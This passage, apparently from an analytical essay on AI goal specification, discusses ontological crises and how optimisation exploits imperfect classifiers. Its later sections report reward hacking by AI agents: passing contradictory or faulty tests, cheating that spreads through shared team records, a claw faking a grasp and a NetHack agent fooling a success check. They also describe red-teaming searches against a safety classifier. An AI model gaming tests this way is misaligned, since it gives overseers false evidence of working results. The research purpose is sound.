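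The study has a more basic limitation for choosing between form and function. All 11 changes affect how an object looks, and none changes only what it can do. A model that rejects a chair after it loses two legs might be responding to the missing shape or to the risk that a sitter would fall. Malt and Johnson separated the two for human participants with descriptions such as a normal-looking boat that no person could board, and researchers could give the same descriptions to models. They could also run a small test with the six unlabelled objects in the paperclip table, which each combine form, function and history differently.

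## When the system's model of the world changes

Every definition so far assumes that the machine can find the objects it is supposed to test. A planner has to score clips that don't exist yet, so it tests objects in its model of the future, and the definition has to refer to something in that model. An *ontology* is the set of basic kinds of thing a system uses to model the world, such as atoms or quantum fields. If the system replaces its ontology with a better one, the definition's terms may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

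### The diamond maximiser

The standard test case is diamond, because it seems to have a precise definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. As with paperclips, the score also depends on how long each atom stays that way. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. If this is still hard, slow computers and complicated human values don't fully explain why goals are difficult to specify.

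Yudkowsky works through two designs in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. The first adapts AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and predicts the data the agent will receive, such as the bits from a webcam. The agent relies most on the programs that have predicted best.

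The designers can interpret a program's predictions, which correspond to bits from the webcam, but not what is inside the program. One successful program might track every atom in a format nobody can read. Another might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and predicts the webcam's output. To count diamonds with that program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and work out from its thoughts how many diamonds it believes exist. No general rule for counting diamonds works for all such programs. If the designers rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, the agent would put such pictures in front of its webcam.

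The second design allows only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them in 1900. Each atom in the model has a number for its element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon's number is 6, so a short program can use these numbers and lists to count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky assumes this agent has everything else it needs, including a fixed rule for turning simulated light into webcam data and physical laws that fit whatever its programmers had observed.

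Then the agent sees evidence of nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses contains a proton, so it can't conclude, as a person would, that atoms have parts. Its simplest explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. On this hypothesis, the diamonds we know are part of the simulation and don't count toward the agent's goal. Only diamonds outside the computer count, and Yudkowsky thinks it is not obvious what the agent would do.

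Adding quantum hypotheses would not help if the utility function still counted only 6s. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-a-million chance to an atomic universe with a giant computer, and the remaining probability to a quantum universe. One plan makes a trillion tonnes of diamond here and nothing outside the computer. Another makes no diamond here but would add a single bonded atom outside the computer, if the computer exists. The agent chooses the second plan because its expected score is one millionth, while the first plan's is zero. A universe in which every outcome scores the same affects the agent's choices no more than one it considers impossible.

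### Rebinding the goal

The designers wanted the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky called this *utility rebinding* and wrote that he knew of no candidate formula for it.

A new ontology can reveal differences the old one did not represent. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons. The definition above includes it by allowing "any number of neutrons", a phrase nobody could have written before learning of neutrons. Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, once people know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Rebinding can therefore require a new value judgement as well as a translation.

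The judgement matters little for diamond. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in living things is carbon-14, so excluding it would rule out almost no carbon, and including it would give the optimiser no reason to make any. The judgement would matter much more for a system that had to protect persons.

Designers today could write their definition in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about those for less than a century and may find something more fundamental. The system's representation could also change without new physics, and Yudkowsky expects it to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovers any. No real system could track every atom, so it would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If it started storing a one-gram stone as "diamond, 1 gram" instead of as 5 × 10²² linked atoms, a utility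 function that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms would count none in the stone.

In comments on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the problem comes from the toy example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, an approach he thinks everyone agrees won't work for real goals. He proposed that the system instead learn what words refer to from its perceptions. If it adopted a new physical theory, it could then relearn the meaning of "programmer" the same way it first learned it. He reported that Bostrom had independently given the same response.

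Modern language models give this objection some support, since they can discuss carbon as an element, a nucleus or a product of quantum fields without losing track of what the word refers to. But a system can represent a concept without pursuing it as a goal, and Christiano also conceded that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

### Two ways to find diamond again

Yudkowsky suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language of objects, causes and categories, which could still describe any world a computer can simulate. The goal would include a search program that finds diamond in the agent's current model and runs again whenever the model changes. The program cannot search for diamond by name, so it needs some other description of it.

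One candidate description, "things that are bound to four similar things", would pick out the 6s in the atomic model and the six-proton nuclei in its successor. It would also pick out silicon, which forms crystals with the same pattern and is more than a hundred times as common as carbon in the Earth's crust. In a model with several levels, even the knots in a fishing net might fit, because string joins each knot to four others.

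A longer version requires each thing to contain six of each of three kinds of part, which for carbon-12 are electrons, protons and neutrons. That excludes silicon and the net. Read strictly, it also excludes carbon-13, about 1.1% of natural carbon, and any atom with a carbon-13 neighbour. An atom in a natural diamond then counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, a probability of 0.989⁵, or about 95%. Losing the other 5% is harmless, but the description fails completely if the new model represents the nucleus only as quarks, because carbon-12 has 18 up quarks and 18 down quarks.

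The other candidate is "the causes of pictures of diamonds". This does not mention the parts of a diamond, so it should still work under any physics in which pictures have causes. But the causes of a photograph of a diamond also include the camera, the lamp and the photographer. The designers would need pictures that vary all of these while keeping the diamond, and some way to exclude glass imitations that look the same. They would also have to fix the set of pictures in advance, or the agent could take new ones of something easier to obtain.

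Yudkowsky adds a stranger difficulty, which he credits to Christiano. Distant superintelligences could simulate many copies of the agent that receive the same data as the original. If the agent predicted this and could not tell whether it was one of the copies, it might conclude that the most probable cause of its pictures was whatever those superintelligences had chosen.

Either description can match several things in the agent's new model. The agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but it would first have to find the programmers in that model.

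### Whether "holds paper" survives better

A functional definition of a paperclip does not refer to atoms, so it stays the same when the system discovers that steel consists of nuclei and electrons. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) splits the general ontology identification problem into several smaller ones, which help to compare the paperclip definition with the definition of diamond.

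The easiest cases have a *bridge law*, a rule that links a term in one theory to a term in another. "A 6 is a nucleus with six protons" is a bridge law, so the definition of diamond is one of these cases. Cases of *multiple realisability*, where one higher-level kind corresponds to many lower-level kinds, are harder. For example, people and chimpanzees both feel pain, but their brains differ. Holding paper is also multiply realisable, because a spring, a staple and a film of water can all do it but share no single arrangement of atoms.

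The machine doesn't need to write that list of arrangements if it tests objects at the everyday scale, by lifting one sheet and checking whether the other nine come up too. That test means the same under Newton's physics and Einstein's, but one worded in terms of resisting the force of gravity would rely on a concept that general relativity replaces with curved spacetime.

However, the machine then has to find sheets, lifting and perhaps users in its new model, and everyday categories can change faster than physics. If the office switches to plastic sheets, the designers have to decide whether holding those counts. Pärnpuu treats such changes of context as a separate problem. In another special case, the goal's object turns out not to exist, as when someone wants to find a sister they never had. A machine with the goal of holding paper would be in a similar position in an office without any.

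| Definition | What the machine must find in a new model | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, by its bonds | Carbon atoms and bonds | The model stops listing separate atoms |
| Paperclip, by shape and alloy | Wire, bends and iron | The model stores clips without their shape |
| Paperclip, by capacity | Sheets, and whether they stay together | New materials make "sheet" unclear |
| Paperclip, by selected function | Makers, their aims and the past | The model describes people without aims |
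| Paperclip, by a classifier of photographs | Nothing new, since it still receives photographs | It classifies pictures instead of objects |

De Blanc is unsatisfied with goals defined over an agent's perceptions, such as a goal that relies on the classifier in the last row. These goals seem to avoid the problem because perceptions stay in the same format when the agent's ontology changes. But designers care about changes in the world, and a goal based on a signal that stands for those changes gives the agent a reason to manipulate the signal.

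A capacity test therefore works better than a definition that names atoms when the only change is new physics, but it works worse for changes at the everyday scale, which a system is likely to encounter sooner.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposed a way to transfer a goal automatically from one model to another, at least when both are very small. Each model has a limited number of hidden states. It specifies the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, and the probability that each state produces a given sensor reading.

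For example, suppose a tray holds one stone. In the old model, the stone is either diamond (D), worth 1, or graphite (G), worth 0. Pressing the left button replaces it with diamond, and pressing the right button replaces it with graphite. A hardness tester shows "hard" for D and "soft" for G. The new model uses unfamiliar physics and has states p and q. The left button always leads to p, for which the tester shows "hard", and the right button always leads to q, for which it shows "soft".

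Let a be the probability that p translates to D, and b the probability that q does. The translated utilities are:

U(p) = a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0 = a

U(q) = b × 1 + (1 − b) × 0 = b

De Blanc ignores the names of the states and chooses the translation that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. After translation into the old model, the chance that p reads "hard" is a, but in the new model it is 1. He measures the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Here it is log₂(1/a) bits, which is 1 bit if a is a half and zero if a is 1. For q, the mismatch is log₂(1/(1 − b)) bits, which is zero if b is 0. The method also finds a translation in the other direction and compares the effects of the buttons. If p matches D and q matches G, everything agrees exactly, so U(p) = 1 and U(q) = 0.

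Suppose the new model has a third state, r, in which the stone is an imitation that also reads "hard", and the left button delivers p half the time and r the other half. If both p and r translate to D, and D translates back to an equal mixture of the two, every prediction again agrees exactly, so the imitation is worth 1. A carbon-14 diamond that behaved the same way would also be worth 1, which may be what the designers want. The method cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only what the sensors and actions reveal.

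In De Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then discovers that the corridor has five. The best of ten searches from random starting points matched the old right-hand end with the new one, as intuition suggests. That end was easy to match because it had its own sensor reading. The new middle location matched the second and third old ones about equally, so an agent that had wanted to stand in the second would have given the new middle a utility of about 0.5.

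De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to finite models with the same sensors and actions. It is impractical for large models, since a model with 100 independent yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if good models tended to contain the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth hopes that they do, because the physical world makes some summaries, or *natural abstractions*, useful to almost any mind. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives the example of gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the energy, the volume and the number of molecules would help a human, an alien or a superintelligence to predict anything about the gas.

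Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this hope into a theorem. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent is *natural* over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the latent.

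The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. Suppose the old model's concept is natural in this sense, the new model makes the same predictions about the two parts, and the new model's latents fully explain the connection between them. Then the new latents determine the old concept, because each part reveals the concept's value and that information has to pass through whatever connects the parts. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee, and that an approximate version holds when the conditions are nearly met.

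Crystal structure looks like a good candidate. An observer can learn the lattice from either of two distant chips of one diamond, and beyond that, knowing one chip helps little in predicting the other. The ability to hold paper is not natural over the parts of a single clip, because someone who sees only the outer loop cannot tell whether the inner one is missing. It might be natural over two clips from the same production run. This comparison favours the physical definition, whereas the one based on new physics favoured the functional definition.

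The theorem provides no method for finding the old concept among the new latents, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also applies only to observations on which the two models agree. That may be enough for diamonds, since a new physical theory has to reproduce most of what people have already measured.

The theory is still incomplete. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that an approximately natural latent can always be replaced by one that the observations nearly determine. For example, a foggy mirror and goose pimples both depend on temperature without determining it exactly, but either might nearly determine whether the room is below some threshold. One step of the proof was invalid, and Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof in August 2026. *The Plan − 2025 Update* treats natural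 latents as a starting point and says that how neural networks represent the world's structure is still a wide open question. One commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind. This could be a problem for any definition that refers to satisfied users, though it matters little for diamond.

Experimenters have studied the same question by comparing neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure how much similarity arises by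 chance, then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text.

After the correction, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the trend of rising similarity largely disappeared. A measure of whether items have the same nearest neighbours in two networks kept its correlation of about 0.85, although the distances between those neighbours differed from one network to the other.

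That could help a designer find diamond in a new model by looking near graphite and gemstones, but it would help less in deciding whether an imitation falls inside the boundary. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so some of the resemblance comes from shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself.

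*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a change in a system's world model. The researchers trained networks to predict what would happen in five simulated environments, each network with a different system for processing images. The networks whose image systems were transformers, the architecture behind most language models, generally became more alike during training. The researchers could also join parts of different networks with a small trained adapter, and several of the combined networks still planned well. But the network that used ResNet, an older kind of image system, stayed different from the others even with longer training. Since all the networks had learned to predict the same environments, a system that switched to a very different architecture might not keep its old concepts in a recognisable form,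 even if the world it modelled had not changed.

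## What search does to an imperfect classifier

Suppose the system's goal survives every change of ontology, so the optimiser can always find the objects its classifier should judge. The designers will probably have tested that classifier on objects they already had, such as clips, staples and cups from an office. Even if it is right about 9,999 out of 10,000, it may not be accurate enough to use as a goal, because the optimiser will build whatever scores highest, and that could be an object of the one kind the classifier gets wrong.

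### The best of n candidates

Imagine a simple optimiser that generates n designs at random, scores them all and builds the best. Let e be the fraction of possible designs that are false positives and score higher than every true member of the category. The probability that a random design is not one of these is 1 − e, so the probability that all n designs avoid them is (1 − e)ⁿ. If the sample contains even one, it wins. The optimiser therefore builds a false positive with probability

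P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.0001, or one design in 10,000, the results are:

| Designs compared | Probability that the best is a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

The classifier is the same in every row. If the designers removed nine-tenths of these errors, the risk would return to the same level once the optimiser compared ten times as many designs, which is a step of one row at the bottom of the table.

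An e this small is hard to detect. If the designers checked 1,000 of the optimiser's random designs by hand, they would have a 90% chance of finding no errors. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% when the optimiser compares 10,000 designs, they would have to check about three million and find no errors. Tests on office supplies are even less informative, because e is a fraction of the designs the optimiser can generate, and offices don't contain clip-shaped specks. High accuracy on ordinary objects is therefore compatible with almost any result under search.

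The formula assumes the optimiser draws its designs independently. Most real searches concentrate on variations of whatever has scored well, so they may reach a false positive much sooner, or get stuck among good designs and never reach one. The formula also assumes the optimiser always builds the highest-scoring design, unlike a quantiliser, which picks at random from the higher-scoring designs.

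The most important assumption is that the false positives outscore every true member. This is realistic for a goal that counts paperclips, which favours the lightest accepted design, but it isn't true of every goal. Let g be the fraction of designs that are true members and outscore every false positive. The best of n designs is then a true member with probability at least 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, which rises with more search. This holds even if the classifier wrongly accepts a fifth of all designs, as long as some true members outscore all of them.

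Board games are a clear example, because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising results from AI research, including a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. In another account, the physicist Mario Krenn asked a program to design quantum optics experiments. He expected a limit of nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a design with ten. After several days of discussion, Krenn concluded that the result was real and relied on a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known about. A strange design with a high score can therefore be a discovery, and the designers may have to investigate it to find out.

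Many tests give only a pass or a fail, so true members and false positives tie for the top score. Suppose a fraction t of designs pass and are true members, and a fraction f pass but are false positives. If the optimiser builds the first design that passes, the probability that it is a false positive is

f / (f + t)

If t is 10% and f is 1%, about 9% of accepted designs are false positives, however many designs the optimiser tries. On a harder problem, where only one design in 10,000 is a true member and f is still 1%, the share is 99%. It rises because good designs are rarer, even though the test is just as accurate at rejecting bad ones.

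Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a much broader conclusion. They argue that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly and that the objective never captures its designers' intent exactly. They think the most plausible result of strong enough optimisation is that the outcome gets worse as the score rises, and that nobody can predict when this will start. The calculation above supports the point about timing, since e is so hard to measure. Whether the outcome gets worse depends on whether the errors are at the top of the scale. A gap between score and intent does not establish that they are, although designers who can't see the top of the scale have little reason to assume it is free of errors.

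### Scores based on appearance or geometry

In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google ran a search against an image classifier to see what it had learned. Their post *Inceptionism* describes how they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make a neural network more confident that the image belonged to a chosen class, while requiring neighbouring pixels to be related as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

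An arm is a useful clue for sorting ordinary photographs, and a classifier that relied on it would make few mistakes. The search made the arm part of the object. Nobody could have predicted this from the network's accuracy on photographs, because a network that ignored arms might have been just as accurate.

In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to put a red brick on top of a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. If both bricks are 4 cm tall, stacking the red one on the blue one raises its underside by 4 cm, but so does turning it upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the brick. This false positive scored the same as a real stack, but training reached it first because flipping a brick is much easier than picking it up and balancing it.

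Another experiment from 2017 used people as the classifier. A simulated claw was supposed to grasp an object, and a person who saw the scene from a single camera repeatedly compared two video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the system learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only seemed to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

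These failures have since been fixed. Image generators can now draw a dumbbell without an arm, partly because they learn what whole images look like instead of just raising the score for one class. Popov's team trained arms that did stack the bricks, using rewards that covered the separate stages of the task. Each failure was obvious to anyone who looked at the result from another angle, and each had a simple remedy. The cases are still useful because they show the mechanism clearly. In all three, the score tracked success on the examples the designers had in mind, and the search found an example they hadn't considered.

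### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers much better evidence about definitions by function, because researchers have measured how often such definitions fail. Researchers used to score generated code largely by its similarity to a reference solution, which is a test of form. If the reference is `a + b`, then `a - b` is nearly identical but wrong, while `sum([b, a])` looks different but works. In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests that run the code. They found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did. Since then, researchers have mainly counted a program as correct if it passes its tests.

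In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined what AI agents do when no correct program can pass the tests. They took problems from two existing collections and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents that the instructions took priority, so the right response was to fail the tests or report the contradiction. This design sets t to zero in the pass-or-fail formula, so every pass is a false positive.

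OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered problems from SWE-bench, a collection based on real software projects, and 54% of another. On short, self-contained problems with a similar alteration, it passed only 2.9%. The rates also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the task:

| Change to the task | Agent | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions about faulty tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
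| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback instead of one | Average of all agents | 33% | 38% |

The last row is a small test of extra search. On the unaltered SWE-bench problems, allowing several attempts raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83%, so the extra search produced more good solutions as well as more bad ones. The benchmark does not measure how often agents would cheat on ordinary problems, most of which have a correct solution.

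*Research Update* (2025) reports a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, and one lacked the main function the task asked for. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

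The agent never saw the developers' tests, so it could not have searched for ways to pass them. The tests still accepted some unsatisfactory work, because they checked what the code did, while the developers also wanted the code to be documented, tidy and easy to maintain.

In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 submissions from five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know which were written by AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the AI submissions that passed the tests.

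The opposite error, rejecting a valid submission, was rare. The maintainers looked at failed submissions for 27 problems, and only one problem had a valid submission among them. Tests that wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject would suit a buyer who picks a passing program at random and then inspects it, but an optimiser needs the reverse. The 68% baseline also shows that the intended category has no sharp boundary, since experienced maintainers disagreed with decisions their own projects had made. The agents had just one attempt each and no feedback from reviewers, and METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired the test collection after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined.

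Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, come closer to measuring what search does. They set agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, and could revise their code repeatedly to pass them. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as real users would use them. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, and a hidden test might do both at once. The researchers measured the gap

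Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the fraction of tests that a program passes. A program that passes every visible test and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. For tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two scores was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. This fits the pass-or-fail formula, since correct programs become rarer as the task gets harder. More capable models had smaller gaps, presumably because more of the programs they write are correct.

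More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. One search strategy always kept the version with the best visible score, as the simple optimiser does. It produced the largest gap with the agent Codex but not with the agent OpenCode. Once nearly every version passes the visible tests, their scores are almost the same, so there is no general reason for the top-scoring version to be better or worse than the rest.

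Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Some of it is probably ordinary failure, because a program can be incomplete without exploiting anything. The difference is small for someone using the visible tests as a goal, since the program is a false positive either way.

### When one false positive leads to more

The assumption of independent draws fails when agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat to pass it. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent had seen another's work. Of the agents that later saw an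 accepted cheat in their team's shared record, 94% cheated too.

If 16 agents worked independently and each had a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. In a team that shares its accepted work, the first false positive can raise the rate for everyone else, so assuming a fixed e would underestimate the risk.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. A classifier can therefore reject a bad design correctly while the search still takes ideas from it. The experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and most began with a cheat that the researcher had planted. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases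 where it could see an accepted cheat.

Other measurements from 2026 show similarly large differences between models:

- In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The usual summary of these tests is a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.
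- The security company Gray Swan tested newer models in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.
- The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench found higher rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model and 78% for Grok.

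The benchmarks use different tasks, so their rates are not comparable with each other or with GPT-5's 76%. But the best models now rarely cheat in at least some settings, which means training can reduce f a great deal. A low rate matters less when an agent has many opportunities to cheat. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

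### Proteins that should bind

In protein design, a score based on form stands in for a function that designers can measure later. They often want a *binder*, a small protein that attaches to a particular target, such as a receptor on a cell. Making and testing a protein takes time, so they generate many designs on a computer and use a program such as AlphaFold to predict the structure each would form with the target. They send the designs with the most confident predictions to a laboratory.

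In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) gathered laboratory results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets. Only about 437 of the designs (11.6%) had bound. They then predicted the structures again with several programs to see which scores would have identified the binders. The best single measure was AlphaFold 3's confidence in the region where the two proteins meet, which had about 1.4 times the average precision of a score designers commonly used.

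A hit rate of 11.6% is good enough to be useful to a designer with a laboratory. If hits were independent, testing 20 proteins would give a 92% chance of finding at least one binder. The designer uses the predicted structures only to narrow the list of candidates, and laboratory tests then show which ones fail. If an optimiser were scored on the prediction alone and manufactured every design that passed, nearly nine-tenths of its proteins would fail to bind at the same hit rate. Searching harder could raise or lower that share.

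BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues described in 2025, searches much more directly by adjusting protein designs to improve AlphaFold 2's predictions. Between 10% and 100% of its designs bound in the laboratory, depending on the target. This is good evidence that strong search against an imperfect classifier can succeed, since for some targets the designs that really bind evidently scored very well. But the designers learned which targets those were by testing the proteins.

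### Language models as part of the search

Dharna and colleagues argue that common sense does not stop a model from making mistakes like those of the flipped brick and the claw, and that models with broad knowledge can even make such failures worse. Several of their accounts involve a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data such as text from the internet.

In one experiment, researchers used a language model's judgements of progress to train an agent for NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It passed the success check 40% of the time, far more often than earlier systems. The researchers watched it play and found that it usually stayed on the first level, where it ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made monsters change their appearance at random, and eventually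 one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the check looked only for the Oracle's symbol beside the player. Earlier agents had been tested with the same check without anyone noticing the flaw. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because the language model made it explore more effectively.

That is an error in a definition by appearance, much like the claw's. In Minecraft, an agent that had first learned from videos of human players found a similar error. A glitch let it display an item in its inventory without making it, and the reward counted the item as obtained. The agent could not use these items, so it never made the tools that required them. An agent trained only on the opening minutes of human play made real items instead. The researchers think it was more likely to carry out the basic steps properly, which kept its search away from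 the false positive.

A language model can also be the classifier. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that made a chatbot give unsafe answers. A trained classifier estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Its collection soon filled with strange prompts that the chatbot answered safely but whose answers the classifier labelled unsafe. This is probably the closest match to the best-of-n calculation among the 26 accounts, because the search used the classifier's confidence as its score and selected prompts for which that confidence was mistaken. Rainbow Teaming then switched to a judge that compared two answers instead of rating one, which proved harder to exploit.

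In another project, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The writer began adding comments that falsely described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the sorter classified them accordingly. The comments described a puzzle's function but were part of its form, and the search could change them more easily than the function. Showing the sorter only the code fixed the problem.

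The 26 accounts show that the same kind of failure occurs with evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and language models, so replacing one search method with another is unlikely to remove it. They can't show how common such failures are, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising ones, so projects where a score worked as expected had little chance of inclusion.

### Comparing the two kinds of score

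The failures differ in what the scores left out:

| Case | What raised the score | What the score left out |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell images | Features common in photographs of dumbbells | Which features belonged to the dumbbell |
| Brick | Height of the underside | What the brick rested on |
| Claw | How the scene looked from one camera | Whether the claw touched the object |
| NetHack | The Oracle's symbol beside the player | Whether the Oracle was there |
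| Large programs | Passing tests of separate features | Whether the features worked together |
| Software projects | Passing the developers' tests | Documentation, style and ease of maintenance |

In the first four rows, the score left out a physical relation or a fact behind the appearance. A functional test would have caught most of these errors. The designers could have pulled the blue brick away to see whether the red one fell, or moved the claw to see whether the object moved with it. In the last two rows, the score measured real performance, but under too few conditions or without counting other things people wanted. The evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio belongs with these two.

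A fusion experiment shows that a functional score can be entirely accurate and still leave out something important. DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a controller to hold hot plasma steady with magnetic coils. Dharna and colleagues describe how it succeeded by using coils that had a different purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists feared damage and asked the team not to do it again. The team then removed the controller's access to those coils and trained it successfully without them.

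Tests replaced likeness as the way to score code, and laboratory measurements overrule predicted structures, but neither fact shows that function is the better choice. Both comparisons use function as the standard of success, so a functional score is bound to do better. A fair comparison needs a third standard, such as the judgement of the maintainers in METR's studies. Passing tests was a poor guide to what those maintainers would accept, but nobody asked them to judge programs that a search had selected for likeness to a reference solution.

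The figures aren't enough to rank the two kinds of definition either. The cases judged by appearance are mostly anecdotes without a failure rate, and nearly all the rates for functional scores come from programming. The experiments also differ in the strength of the search, the difficulty of the task and the decade. To compare the definitions properly, researchers would have to run the same search on the same set of designs, once for each score, and have people who knew neither score judge the winners. They would then repeat this with more search to see which set of winners got worse first.

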